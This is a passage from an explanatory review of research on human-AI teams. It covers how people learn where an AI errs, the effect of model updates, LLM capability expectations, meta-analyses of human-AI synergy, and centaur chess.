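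| Accepts every answer | 90 | 80 |
| Recognises half of Y's bad cases and decides those herself | 90 | 88.5 |
| Recognises all of Y's bad cases and decides those herself | 90 | 97 |

She has no reason to overrule any particular answer from X unless she is right more than 90% of the time herself. Knowing a single fact about Y raises her accuracy with it by 17 points, so a developer would have to raise X's accuracy from 90% to more than 97% to make X the better choice for her.

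The advantage disappears quickly if her knowledge is patchy, because she has to recognise at least 12 of the 20 bad cases before Y beats X. She also has to be good at those cases herself. If she could get only 5 of the 20 right on her own, she would reach 85 with Y even if she recognised all 20, and she should choose X. Knowing an AI's errors can't help anyone correct more errors than it makes, so the same knowledge is worth far less with an AI that is right 99 times in 100.

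### Learning where Marvin fails

Bansal and colleagues built a game to test whether people can learn an error boundary. Online workers inspected objects on an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommended labeling each one "defective" or "not defective." The worker could accept the label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always gave the correct label but earned nothing. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so workers could learn when Marvin failed but not how to spot defects on their own.

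With these payoffs, someone who always accepts advice from a Marvin that is right 80% of the time earns nothing on average, because four gains of 4 cents cancel one loss of 16 cents. Someone who knows exactly when Marvin is wrong earns $3.20 per 100 objects.

On average, workers' choices moved closer to the best possible ones as the game went on. One worker's AI, called Marvin, failed on every small circle. She learned to overrule it on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, learned to overrule it on those too, and then made another mistake on a red one before she treated all small circles alike. She made most of her mistakes before round 45, even though the pattern involved only two of the three features she could see.

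Some of Marvin's error patterns were easier to learn than others. Teams scored higher when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. Inconsistent errors were also harder to learn. Workers still improved over time when Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects in its bad category and on nothing else. But when it failed on 85% of that category and 15% of all other objects, the share of workers choosing the best action stayed close to half.

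Some of that last result may reflect caution rather than confusion. Outside the bad category, accepting Marvin's advice was still the best action, but it earned an average of only 1 cent per object when Marvin made errors on 15% of those objects, compared with 4 cents when the boundary was clean. A worker who had learned the pattern perfectly might still have pressed "compute" to avoid a 16-cent loss.

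Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate AIs can produce different team results, and they advise developers to prefer models whose errors are simple and consistent. Their experiment supports this for a task involving coloured shapes, in which workers found out after every choice whether it had been right. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the bottom quarter of scorers to remove spam. This probably also removed some honest workers who never worked out the pattern in the AI's errors, so the experiment may overstate how easily people learn it. As late as July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper on the same question, noted that little research had compared different patterns of error.

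### When an improvement hurts

Releasing a better version of an AI can make what users have learned about its errors obsolete. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she knows she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

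Some invented numbers show how this could leave her worse off. The old system misjudges 50 of 1,000 patients, and all 50 are younger. She knows to check younger patients more closely and catches 40 of the errors, so the pair gets 990 right. The new system misjudges only 20, but they are patients she has learned not to check, so she catches none and the pair gets 980 right.

In a test of this with the Marvin game, workers played 150 rounds, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new version's errors were a subset of the old ones. If it had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, the new version made some errors that the old one had not. Workers scored higher with the first kind of update than with no update, but lower with the second kind, even though the AI had become more accurate.

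This is the clearest experimental support so far for the harm reading of the claim, that more capability makes things worse if understanding stays the same. But the harm was at least partly temporary, since performance steadied again once workers had relearned the boundary. It also depended heavily on the payoffs. A worker who adapted instantly could gain only about 15 cents from the update over the remaining 75 rounds, while accepting a single new error cost 16 cents. In a job where errors do little damage, or where the AI improves by 30 points instead of 5, the benefits of the update would probably outweigh the disruption.

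Bansal and colleagues tested whether real updates introduce new errors. They trained simple models on 200 examples each, using data on reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, and then retrained them on 5,000. For each update, they calculated a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also got right. The new models performed better in every test, but the compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%.

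The lowest score, 40% for one of the models of hospital deaths, is hard to interpret. A new model that keeps only 40% of the old model's right answers can have more right answers overall only if the old model was right on fewer than 62.5% of cases. So either the old model was poor, or the new one was better in a different sense. The researchers measured improvement by how well a model ranks patients by risk, which can rise while the number of right answers falls. Even a score of 76% is reason to worry about updates, though, because it means that about a quarter of the answers a user had learned to rely on are now wrong.

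Their remedy is to change what the model learns from. Training normally reduces a quantity L, the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the truth. They replace it with

L + λ · D

where D is the same loss counted only on the cases the old model got right. A developer who sets λ higher punishes new errors more heavily. In their simulations, developers could usually gain some compatibility at little cost in accuracy, but further gains cost more. A developer who has to choose between accuracy and compatibility is therefore choosing between capability and the understanding that users already have, and for once both are measured on the same cases.

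### Guessing what a chatbot can do

Marvin's objects had only a handful of features, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answers questions about almost anything, so nobody can learn its error boundary by trying every kind of question. People try a few and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. It describes how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief that it will answer another correctly.

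They give an example in which a user's knowledge of the AI's strengths and errors matters more than its capability. One model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. A second can also answer every multivariable calculus question, but no questions on easier single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve hard calculus will naturally assume that it can do easy calculus too, and will rely on it for all three subjects, whereas she uses the first only for arithmetic. With ten questions in each subject, the first model gives her 10 right answers and no wrong ones, while the second gives her 20 right and 10 wrong, an error rate of one third.

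The two models are equally useful to her if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. The weaker model is better for her only if a wrong answer does more harm than that, as it would in medicine.

To measure how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to make a difference. BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict the changes fairly well. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

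Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions to stand in for users and compared them with what eight language models actually got right. For each question, a model's score is

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the user's belief that it will be correct, and α is how much weight wrong answers get. Users therefore raise the score by trusting right answers and doubting wrong ones. A larger α describes a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when b reaches α / (1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The scores below, which the researchers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are for GPT-4, the most capable model in the test, and two others:

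| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the first two thresholds and the worst at the last. The researchers attribute this to false confidence, where people see a strong model succeed and conclude too much from that success. They found similar failures with Llama-2, which correctly tracked players' positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

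This is weaker evidence than the reversal in the ranking suggests. The gap at the 99% threshold is 0.013, from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, and BERT supplied the beliefs, so nobody in this part of the study chose anything. At that threshold, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, and the rescaling divides by their number. The score is therefore close to the average doubt users would have about a wrong answer, which was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, and making fewer errors barely improves GPT-4's score. If users' average belief in wrong answers is 62% for a model that gets 30 questions in 100 wrong, and 61% for a model that gets 60 wrong, they can expect to trust about 19 errors from the first and 37 from the second. The study gives good reason to think that people misjudge strong models at least as badly as weak ones, but it doesn't establish that they would suffer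 more mistakes with a strong model.

No one seems to have published a retest on models from 2025 or 2026. The result could have changed in either direction. Newer models may fail on fewer of the easy questions that surprise people, and users have had several more years to learn what such models do badly.

People also start with high expectations of AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports a January 2023 experiment in which 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated how well a partner had done on the same set. Participants who received no feedback thought an AI partner had beaten them by an average of 3 questions per set, compared with 0.8 for a human partner. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. This expectation may do more harm than the first, because someone who thinks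 an AI is about equally good at everything has no reason to look for an error boundary.

### Who works well with an AI

If understanding an AI helps, people who are better at working out what others know might get more from using one. Riedl and Weidmann (2025) tested this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, using data from 667 participants who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI. They used a statistical model that accounted for each problem's difficulty to separate people's ability to solve problems alone from their ability to solve them with the AI, and found that the two were distinct. People who were better at perspective-taking (inferring and adapting to another's point of view) did better with the AI but no better alone.

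The AI's capability also mattered. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and that Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. They call these gains synergy, but the comparison is with the person alone, so the gains are augmentation in the terms used here.

*Your smartest employees might be your worst AI collaborators* (2025), a company's blog post about the preprint, reports that GPT-4o scored 71% alone and Llama 39%, while people working with Llama scored 78%. If these secondhand figures are right, GPT-4o's lead over Llama, the less capable model, shrank from 32 points to 6 when people worked with the models.

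If the gains and the percentages are also on the same scale, people got about 55% alone and about 84% with GPT-4o. The pair with Llama then beat its better member by 23 points, and the pair with GPT-4o beat its better member by 13. Strict synergy was greater with the weaker model, but people still got more answers right with GPT-4o. Part of the narrowing may simply reflect limited room to improve, since a team that already gets 78% can gain at most another 22 points.

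The finding about perspective-taking is harder to interpret because it is a correlation, and perspective-taking may not have caused the better results. People who are good at it may also write clearer requests or have more practice with chatbots. General intelligence is a less likely explanation, since it should also have helped them when they worked alone. Riedl and Weidmann also report that the quality of the AI's answers rose and fell with moment-to-moment changes in the same person's perspective-taking, which counts against explanations based on fixed traits. But a person who finds a problem interesting might both think harder about what the AI needs to know and work harder in general.

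The correlation also can't show that these people had a more accurate picture of the AI. Someone may explain a problem carefully, as she would to a new colleague, without knowing which problems the AI gets wrong. Explaining carefully is closer to building common ground than to learning the AI's error boundary. Nobody trained participants to take the AI's perspective, so we don't know whether such training would help, or whether any gain would exceed the 6 points that separate the two models.

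### Telling people where the AI fails

The most direct way to improve people's understanding of an AI is to describe its weaknesses. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments in which people could read descriptions of how an AI performed on particular groups of cases, including its common failures. The descriptions sometimes improved the team's results. They helped less when the failures were already obvious, or when people couldn't correct the AI's answer even after learning that it was wrong. The second limit also applies to the example of X and Y, where knowing about Y's 20 bad cases helps only a person who can solve them.

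The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. People can evidently use an AI better without feeling differently about it, so trust surveys are a poor way to tell whether users understand a system.

A description of an AI's weak spots also requires the developer to know them in advance and to update the description with every new version. This is feasible for a system that does one job, such as reading X-rays, but a complete description for a chatbot may be impossible to write and would be too long for anyone to read.

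### Stated confidence

An AI could instead say how sure it is of each answer, so the user wouldn't have to learn a general rule. This works only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) examines whether people can still improve language models' predictions of the results of neuroscience studies, even though the models outperform people at this task. It names calibration of both partners as one of two key conditions for a team to beat its better member.

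Suppose a scientist is 95% sure that a study found an effect, and an AI is 70% sure that it didn't. If both are well calibrated and their evidence is independent, their odds can be multiplied. Hers are 19 to 1 in favour and the AI's are 3 to 7, so the combined odds are about 8 to 1, or an 89% probability that she is right. On another question the AI might be the surer of the two, and the combined odds would favour its answer, so the worse judge overall can still correct the better one.

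*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) notes that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically. A computer can do the combining, and the pair outperforms both of its members even though neither understands the other. This counts against the claim that shared understanding matters most. However, the method works for tasks with a fixed set of answers and would be little use to someone writing a program or a novel with an AI.

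The results are less encouraging when people see the AI's confidence and have to combine it with their own. The meta-analysis of human–AI teams covered in the next section found that displaying confidence did not lead to synergy. This may be because people have trouble interpreting probabilities, a possibility that Bansal and colleagues raise.

### Explanations and feedback

Developers have often tried to help users by having the AI explain how it reached an answer. The same meta-analysis found that such explanations didn't produce synergy either. Berger and colleagues suspected that the experiments gave people no chance to learn how useful the explanations were, so they reexamined its 74 studies. The typical study had a single session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions with such feedback. By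 comparison, the worker who had to learn about small circles got feedback on every round and still made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

Berger and colleagues then compared conditions with and without feedback. They measured synergy in standard deviations, with positive numbers where the team beat its better member and negative ones where it did worse:

| Conditions that gave explanations | Number of results | Estimated synergy | 95% interval |
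| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Knowing an AI's errors plausibly matters because it helps people interpret the AI's explanations. An explanation might reveal that a model judged an X-ray mainly by a shadow near the ribs, but this helps the radiologist little unless she also knows that the model tends to be wrong when it relies on that shadow. Holstein and Satzger (2025) make a similar distinction in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, which presents a theoretical framework they have not yet tested. They propose that transparent reasoning helps people learn how the AI processes information, while feedback on performance helps them learn which partner is better at what. Someone who knows only how the AI processes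 information could follow every step of an answer and still not know whether to accept it.

The negative result without feedback is better supported than the positive result with feedback, which rests on 24 results from at most 10 studies and has an interval that includes zero. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, though the pattern held when the researchers controlled for the characteristics recorded in the original meta-analysis. The figures compare each team with its better member, not with the same team working without explanations, so they don't show that explanations made people worse at the task. Berger and colleagues describe their reanalysis as "by no means definitive", and the obvious next step is an experiment that varies both explanations and feedback.

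Feedback can quickly improve people's estimates of an AI's overall score. In Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment, participants who learned their partner's true score after each set made most of their adjustment within four to six sets. Even after 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 questions higher than people matched to those AIs for accuracy. An overall score is also much easier to learn than an error boundary. A person who sees 30 cases from an AI that is right 90% of the time will see about three errors, which is very little evidence of what the errors have in common.

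Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour, and a bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan. In such jobs, people can work with an AI for years and learn little about where it fails, unless someone checks a sample of its answers and tells them the results.

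## Does greater capability make shared understanding less important?

Since it takes so much feedback to learn where an AI fails, it may be better to build an AI that fails less often. A developer can remove an error for every user at once, whereas each user has to learn the AI's error boundary separately and may have to start again after an update.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a medical trial that seems to support this view. Physicians working without GPT-4 had a median score of 74% for diagnostic reasoning, physicians who could use it scored 76%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. On this view, the physicians were an obstacle, and the AI should have handled the cases by itself. But the result could also show the importance of understanding, since the physicians may have gained only 2 of a possible 18 points because they didn't know how to use GPT-4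 or when to believe it.

### When the team does worse than its better member

The trial fits a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis from the previous section, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

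The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted the results to a common one, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from their average. A small correction keeps small samples from exaggerating the difference. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.64 is a difference of about 6 marks.

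| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team against the human alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where the human was the stronger partner | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was the stronger partner | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but the team usually did worse than its better member alone. Teams did better than either member alone when the person was stronger, but much worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. These two cases, shown in the last two rows, differ by a full standard deviation.

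People still gained more from working with an AI when it was the stronger partner. Where the person was stronger, synergy and augmentation are the same comparison, so people gained about 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was stronger, they gained 0.74. Adding that gain to the amount by which the team trailed the AI, which is only roughly right, puts the AI about 1.28 standard deviations ahead of people working alone. Working with it closed a little over half of that gap. On this evidence, someone who cares about how much the AI helps her, and not about whether the team beats the AI, should prefer the stronger AI.

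The evidence is indirect, though, because the stronger and weaker AIs were mostly doing different tasks. Margondai and colleagues mention an experiment that varied the AI's quality within one job and had the opposite result. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. This supports the harm reading, but one experiment can't outweigh the general pattern.

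Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from a single study, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AIs of the same accuracy:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Malone and his colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, and Malone says much the same in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A simpler explanation is that people who can tell a fake review from a real one only 55% of the time, when chance is 50%, know almost nothing that the AI could use.

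### The same question with generative AI

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly used older systems that classify or predict. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed list of options, and synergy in those tasks was −0.27. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, it was +0.19. That figure came from only 34 results and its confidence interval included zero, but it gave some hope that generative AI would be a better partner.

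In October 2026 the same researchers published an update that covers only generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes AI agents that search for papers, decide which ones qualify, extract the numbers and redo the analysis as new studies appear. The agents went through 15,495 records and kept 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Augmentation was 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

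The first figure pools 1,955 effect sizes, each comparing a team with people working alone. The second pools only 171, from 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured what the AI could do by itself. We also can't conclude that synergy has got worse since 2024, because the intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap a good deal. When the researchers left out eight outlying experiments, the estimate moved to −0.20. We can therefore be fairly confident that the average is negative, but not about its size.

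As in 2024, AI helped people more when it was better than they were. Two features of how people and AI worked together also mattered:

- **Division of labour.** Teams in which the human and the AI handled different parts of the task had more augmentation and more synergy.
- **Explanations.** People gained more from an AI that explained itself. The researchers report no such link with synergy, though 171 effect sizes could easily miss one.

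The finding on explanations is new, since the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations on either measure. The finding on division of labour fits the importance of knowing who knows what in human teams. But when a task is divided, whoever designs the process needs this knowledge, while a worker who handles only her own part may need to understand very little about the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory, because experiments that divide the labour may also differ from the others in their participants, task or AI. They tested each feature separately and didn't correct for the number of tests. Testing a dozen irrelevant features this way gives a 46% chance of at least one result that looks significant, so the link between division of labour and synergy (p = 0.031) could be due to chance. They also found that smaller experiments reported larger augmentation,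 so the estimate of 0.53 may be too high.

The agents may have made mistakes too. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent built on a different company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the final inclusion decisions. The auditing agent found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it checked, but Vaccaro and colleagues note that different models may still make similar errors. The estimates also cover only one of the three kinds of benefit, better results now, and not learning or the retention of skill.

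### A ceiling on what a person can add

There is also a mathematical reason to expect less from human partners as AI improves. Suppose an AI alone is right with probability a, and the team's answer is always either the person's or the AI's. The team can then be right only if at least one of them is. Let h be the share of the AI's errors on which the person has the right answer. Even if the team always picks the right answer when one of them has it, its accuracy is at most

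a + (1 − a) · h

Since h can't be more than 1, the person can add at most 1 − a. That is 30 percentage points if the AI is right 70% of the time, and 2 points if it is right 98% of the time.

In the previous section's example, AI Y was right 80% of the time, and a user who knew exactly where it failed could correct 17 of its 20 errors. The table shows what a partner that good could add to other AIs:

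| Accuracy of the AI alone | Most that any partner can add | Added by a partner who corrects 85% of its errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 30 points | 25.5 points |
| 80% | 20 points | 17 points |
| 90% | 10 points | 8.5 points |
| 98% | 2 points | 1.7 points |

The user who understood Y perfectly reached 97%. An AI that is right 98% of the time does better on its own, even if she has no idea where its errors are. The marginal reading of "understanding matters more" is therefore false for her, since raising capability from 80% to 98% helps her more than learning everything about Y would. The threshold reading is also false, because she can get 98% just by accepting the AI's answers.

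As the AI improves, she can contribute less but can still do as much damage. If she wrongly overrules one in 50 of Y's right answers, she loses 1.6 points and is still more than 15 points ahead. If she does the same with the 98% AI, she loses almost 2 points, more than the 1.7 she could gain by correcting its errors. To be of any use, she therefore needs to know the AI's errors more exactly, and since she gains less from knowing them, she may reasonably decide that learning them isn't worth the effort.

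Two percentage points can still matter a great deal. An AI that reads a million X-rays with 98% accuracy gets 20,000 wrong, and a partner who caught 85% of those errors without adding any would prevent 17,000. The ceiling limits how many errors a person can correct, but it doesn't measure how serious they are. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions. When rare errors are extremely harmful, it may be worth keeping people involved even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average.

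It also rests on three strong assumptions. First, there must be a fixed question with a right answer that someone could in principle check, which suits diagnosing a fracture better than designing a school. Second, the AI's accuracy must not depend on the person. A doctor who tells the AI that her patient doesn't take his pills may turn a wrong answer into a right one, which raises a itself. Third, the person and the AI must not produce an answer that neither would have given alone. Even averaging their two estimates breaks this assumption, because the average is a new answer. All three assumptions fail in much of what people do with chatbots, such as drafting a contract over several rounds, and nobody knows whether there is a ceiling in these cases or what it is.

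### When both make the same mistakes

The ceiling is generous because it assumes that the person is right whenever the AI is wrong and that the team can tell. Other formal results cover cases where neither assumption holds. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises a model by Donahue and colleagues (2022) that divides a job into types of case and gives each partner an error rate for each type. In this model, a team can't beat its better member if one partner is at least as good as the other on every type, or if each partner's error rate is the same across all types.

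This shifts attention from average capability to how capability varies across cases. A doctor who is worse than an AI overall can still improve its results if she is better with, say, very young children. If the next version of the AI is better than she is with young children too, then in this model she can no longer improve its results, however well she understands the AI.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (May 2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu claim that once a person's and an AI's errors are correlated above a certain threshold, no rule that combines their answers using each partner's confidence lets the team beat its better member. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI that had labelled the same images. Pairs below the threshold could gain 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from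 zero.

The general idea is sound, but the exact threshold is doubtful. Guo and colleagues' formula is accurate only for partners who do little better than chance. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a threshold of 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. There may be no sharp threshold. In a textbook version of this kind of model, each partner sees the truth through random noise, and the team adds up their evidence. If each partner is right 80% of the time, together they are right 88% of the time when their noise is uncorrelated and 81% when the correlation is 0.8. The gain disappears only at a correlation of 1. It is safer to conclude that a partner adds less the more she shares the AI's mistakes, and that at some point the gain isn't worth her time.

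Guo and colleagues also exclude teams that reach new answers through discussion, so their limits apply to a radiologist who compares her reading with an AI's, but not to two partners who argue about an X-ray until one notices something new.

### From two amateurs to a machine on its own

Chess players tried human–AI teams long before these formal results. In June 2005 the website Playchess hosted a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could use any help they liked. Teams of people and chess engines became known as centaurs. Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine with up to 32 processors, entered but failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). A few days later, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player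 in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a freestyle chess tournament using three ordinary computers. Their American ratings were 1685 and about 1400, and some of the grandmasters in the event were rated 1,000 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind can expect to score about 0.3% of the points without help. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that in the final they beat a grandmaster, who also had computers and a strong human colleague, by 2.5 points to 1.5.

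Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked two or three promising moves, investigated them separately, and compared different engines' evaluations of each. The strengths they listed included an "extensive knowledge of each chess engine used" and of how it evaluated certain kinds of position. They also knew that engines tended to miss what lay just beyond their search depth. In one game of the final, they rejected the move nearly all their engines preferred, because they thought another would force their opponent into an awkward regrouping, and they went on to win.

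This is perhaps the best-known case of people with little skill but a good understanding of their machines beating people with far more skill. But it is only one tournament, and the explanation comes from the winners. They had also prepared their openings thoroughly, and Stephen had tested the one they used in that game in hundreds of engine games, so they knew a good deal about the task as well as about their engines.

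Machines soon did better on their own. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine without a human partner came first among 112 entrants in the sixth of these tournaments and qualified for its final (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Even so, *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that a centaur consistently took first place in the eight tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. People often say that engines have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. This is plausible, because an engine that rarely errs leaves little to correct, but tournaments that ended in 2008 can't confirm it.

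### What the "bitter lesson" implies

Engines became this strong without learning to think about chess as people do. The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) uses chess as an example in *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more and more computation have eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The machine that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton recalls that this dismayed researchers who had spent years trying to give programs a human understanding of the game.

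Sutton's essay is about how to make machines capable, and it doesn't discuss whether people benefit from working with them. But it seriously challenges Collins and colleagues' preference for thought partners with explicit, built-in models. If Sutton is right, a system that learns such models from enough data will eventually outperform one whose designers built them in by hand.

Even if Sutton is right, it would be no less important for an AI to understand its user. Maia and the attuned agent from the skill-compatibility study show that general learning methods can produce a kind of understanding of human play, so Sutton's argument counts against only one way of building an AI that understands us. It also gives no reason to expect we will understand the AI, and a machine that learned chess without human ideas could well be harder to follow.

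### Can a far weaker partner still help?

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested whether a much weaker chess player can still help a much stronger one. They simulated centaurs with the same two programs as in the skill-compatibility study, with Maia as the human and Leela as the machine. The team played against a third engine, and when Maia and Leela proposed different moves, a "manager" chose between them. This let the researchers separate skill at chess from skill at knowing which partner to trust.

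They began with a version of Leela about as strong as Maia and compared several managers. Scores are the share of points won:

| Who decides | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| A strong chess engine that judges both moves | up to 0.50 |
| A manager trained only to tell which partner does better in which positions | 0.54 |
| An "oracle" that plays out both moves in advance | 0.80 |

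In this team of equals, knowing the partners was more useful than knowing chess. The trained manager never saw the moves it was choosing between, but it did better than an expert that would have scored 0.94 if free to play its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the expert overestimated its team because it judged each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself. Leela made the same mistake in the skill-compatibility study.

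The advantage did not last as the researchers made Leela stronger. At the first step up, both managers still improved on Leela alone, but the expert did better than the trained manager. At the next two steps, only the oracle still improved on Leela, by a considerable margin. It seldom chose Maia's move, so the weaker partner's value seemed to lie in a few important decisions.

Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that even very unequal teams have a lot of potential. That may be too optimistic, because the oracle knows how the opponent will reply, which no real manager does. With that much foresight, a choice between any two moves is valuable, even if the second comes from a poor player. Replacing Maia with a program that plays random legal moves would test this. If the oracle still gained a lot, its success would come from foresight and not from anything human-like in Maia's play.

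The researchers also looked for a rule that a person could use. They compared the positions in which the trained manager preferred Maia with those in which it preferred Leela, using familiar chess features such as the number of pieces left and king safety. No single feature made much difference, and a simple weighted sum of them didn't work either. So even where one partner has advantages, it may be impossible to describe those advantages in terms a human player could learn. Shoresh and Loewenstein didn't test people, who might notice things that their managers missed.

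### Nothing to add, or no idea when to add it?

The negative synergy figures may be due to people and AIs understanding each other badly, rather than to people having nothing to contribute.

Part of this must be right. Someone who knew she had nothing to add to a stronger AI would accept all its answers, so her team would do exactly as well as the AI and synergy would be zero. For synergy to fall to −0.54, people have to change more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Those changes are mistakes about when to rely on the AI, though not always failures of understanding. Some participants may not have cared enough to think about it, and in the 2026 update, people recruited on crowdwork websites gained less from AI than others did.

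However, better understanding might only raise the figure to zero, and an employer can achieve that without teaching anyone anything, by letting the AI decide. To show that people have something to add, we need evidence that they are right where the AI is wrong and can recognize those cases.

The hotel reviews show how easy it is to overestimate a team's potential. The AI got 27% of them wrong. If the participants' errors were unrelated to the AI's, they were right on 55% of those, and a team that always knew which answer to trust would have reached 88% accuracy instead of 69%. Nearly all of this apparent potential comes from assuming that the team can always tell who is right, rather than from what the participants knew. A coin would be right on half of the AI's errors, so a team that always knew whether to follow the AI or the coin would reach 86.5%.

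Better evidence comes from experiments in which people did improve on a stronger AI. In Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, 69 participants in a classroom experiment managed the stock of a shop over many rounds. A standard formula suggested how much to order, and in some games a language model then adjusted the suggestion and gave its reasons. Results are on a common scale for profit:

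| Who decides | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Formula and language model, no person | 0.482 |
| Person, with the formula's advice only | 0.466 |
| Person, with advice from the formula and the language model | 0.534 |
| Formula and language model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

The AI did slightly better than the people who had only the formula, but the people who had its advice did better than the AI alone. Baek and colleagues also estimated that at least 30% to 60% of individuals, depending on the game, did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. People helped most when the model got the situation wrong, for instance when it did not detect that a delivery had gone missing.

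Participants could read the model's reasons and see the results of their orders in every round. In their reanalysis of the 2024 studies (see the previous section), Berger and colleagues found the most positive estimates of synergy where people had both explanations and feedback. This experiment therefore fits the view that people need a chance to learn about their partner. However, it didn't vary explanations or feedback, and people may have noticed the missing deliveries through common sense. The last row of the table shows that when people could give guidance only every few rounds, the team scored no better than the AI alone, and apparently a little worse.

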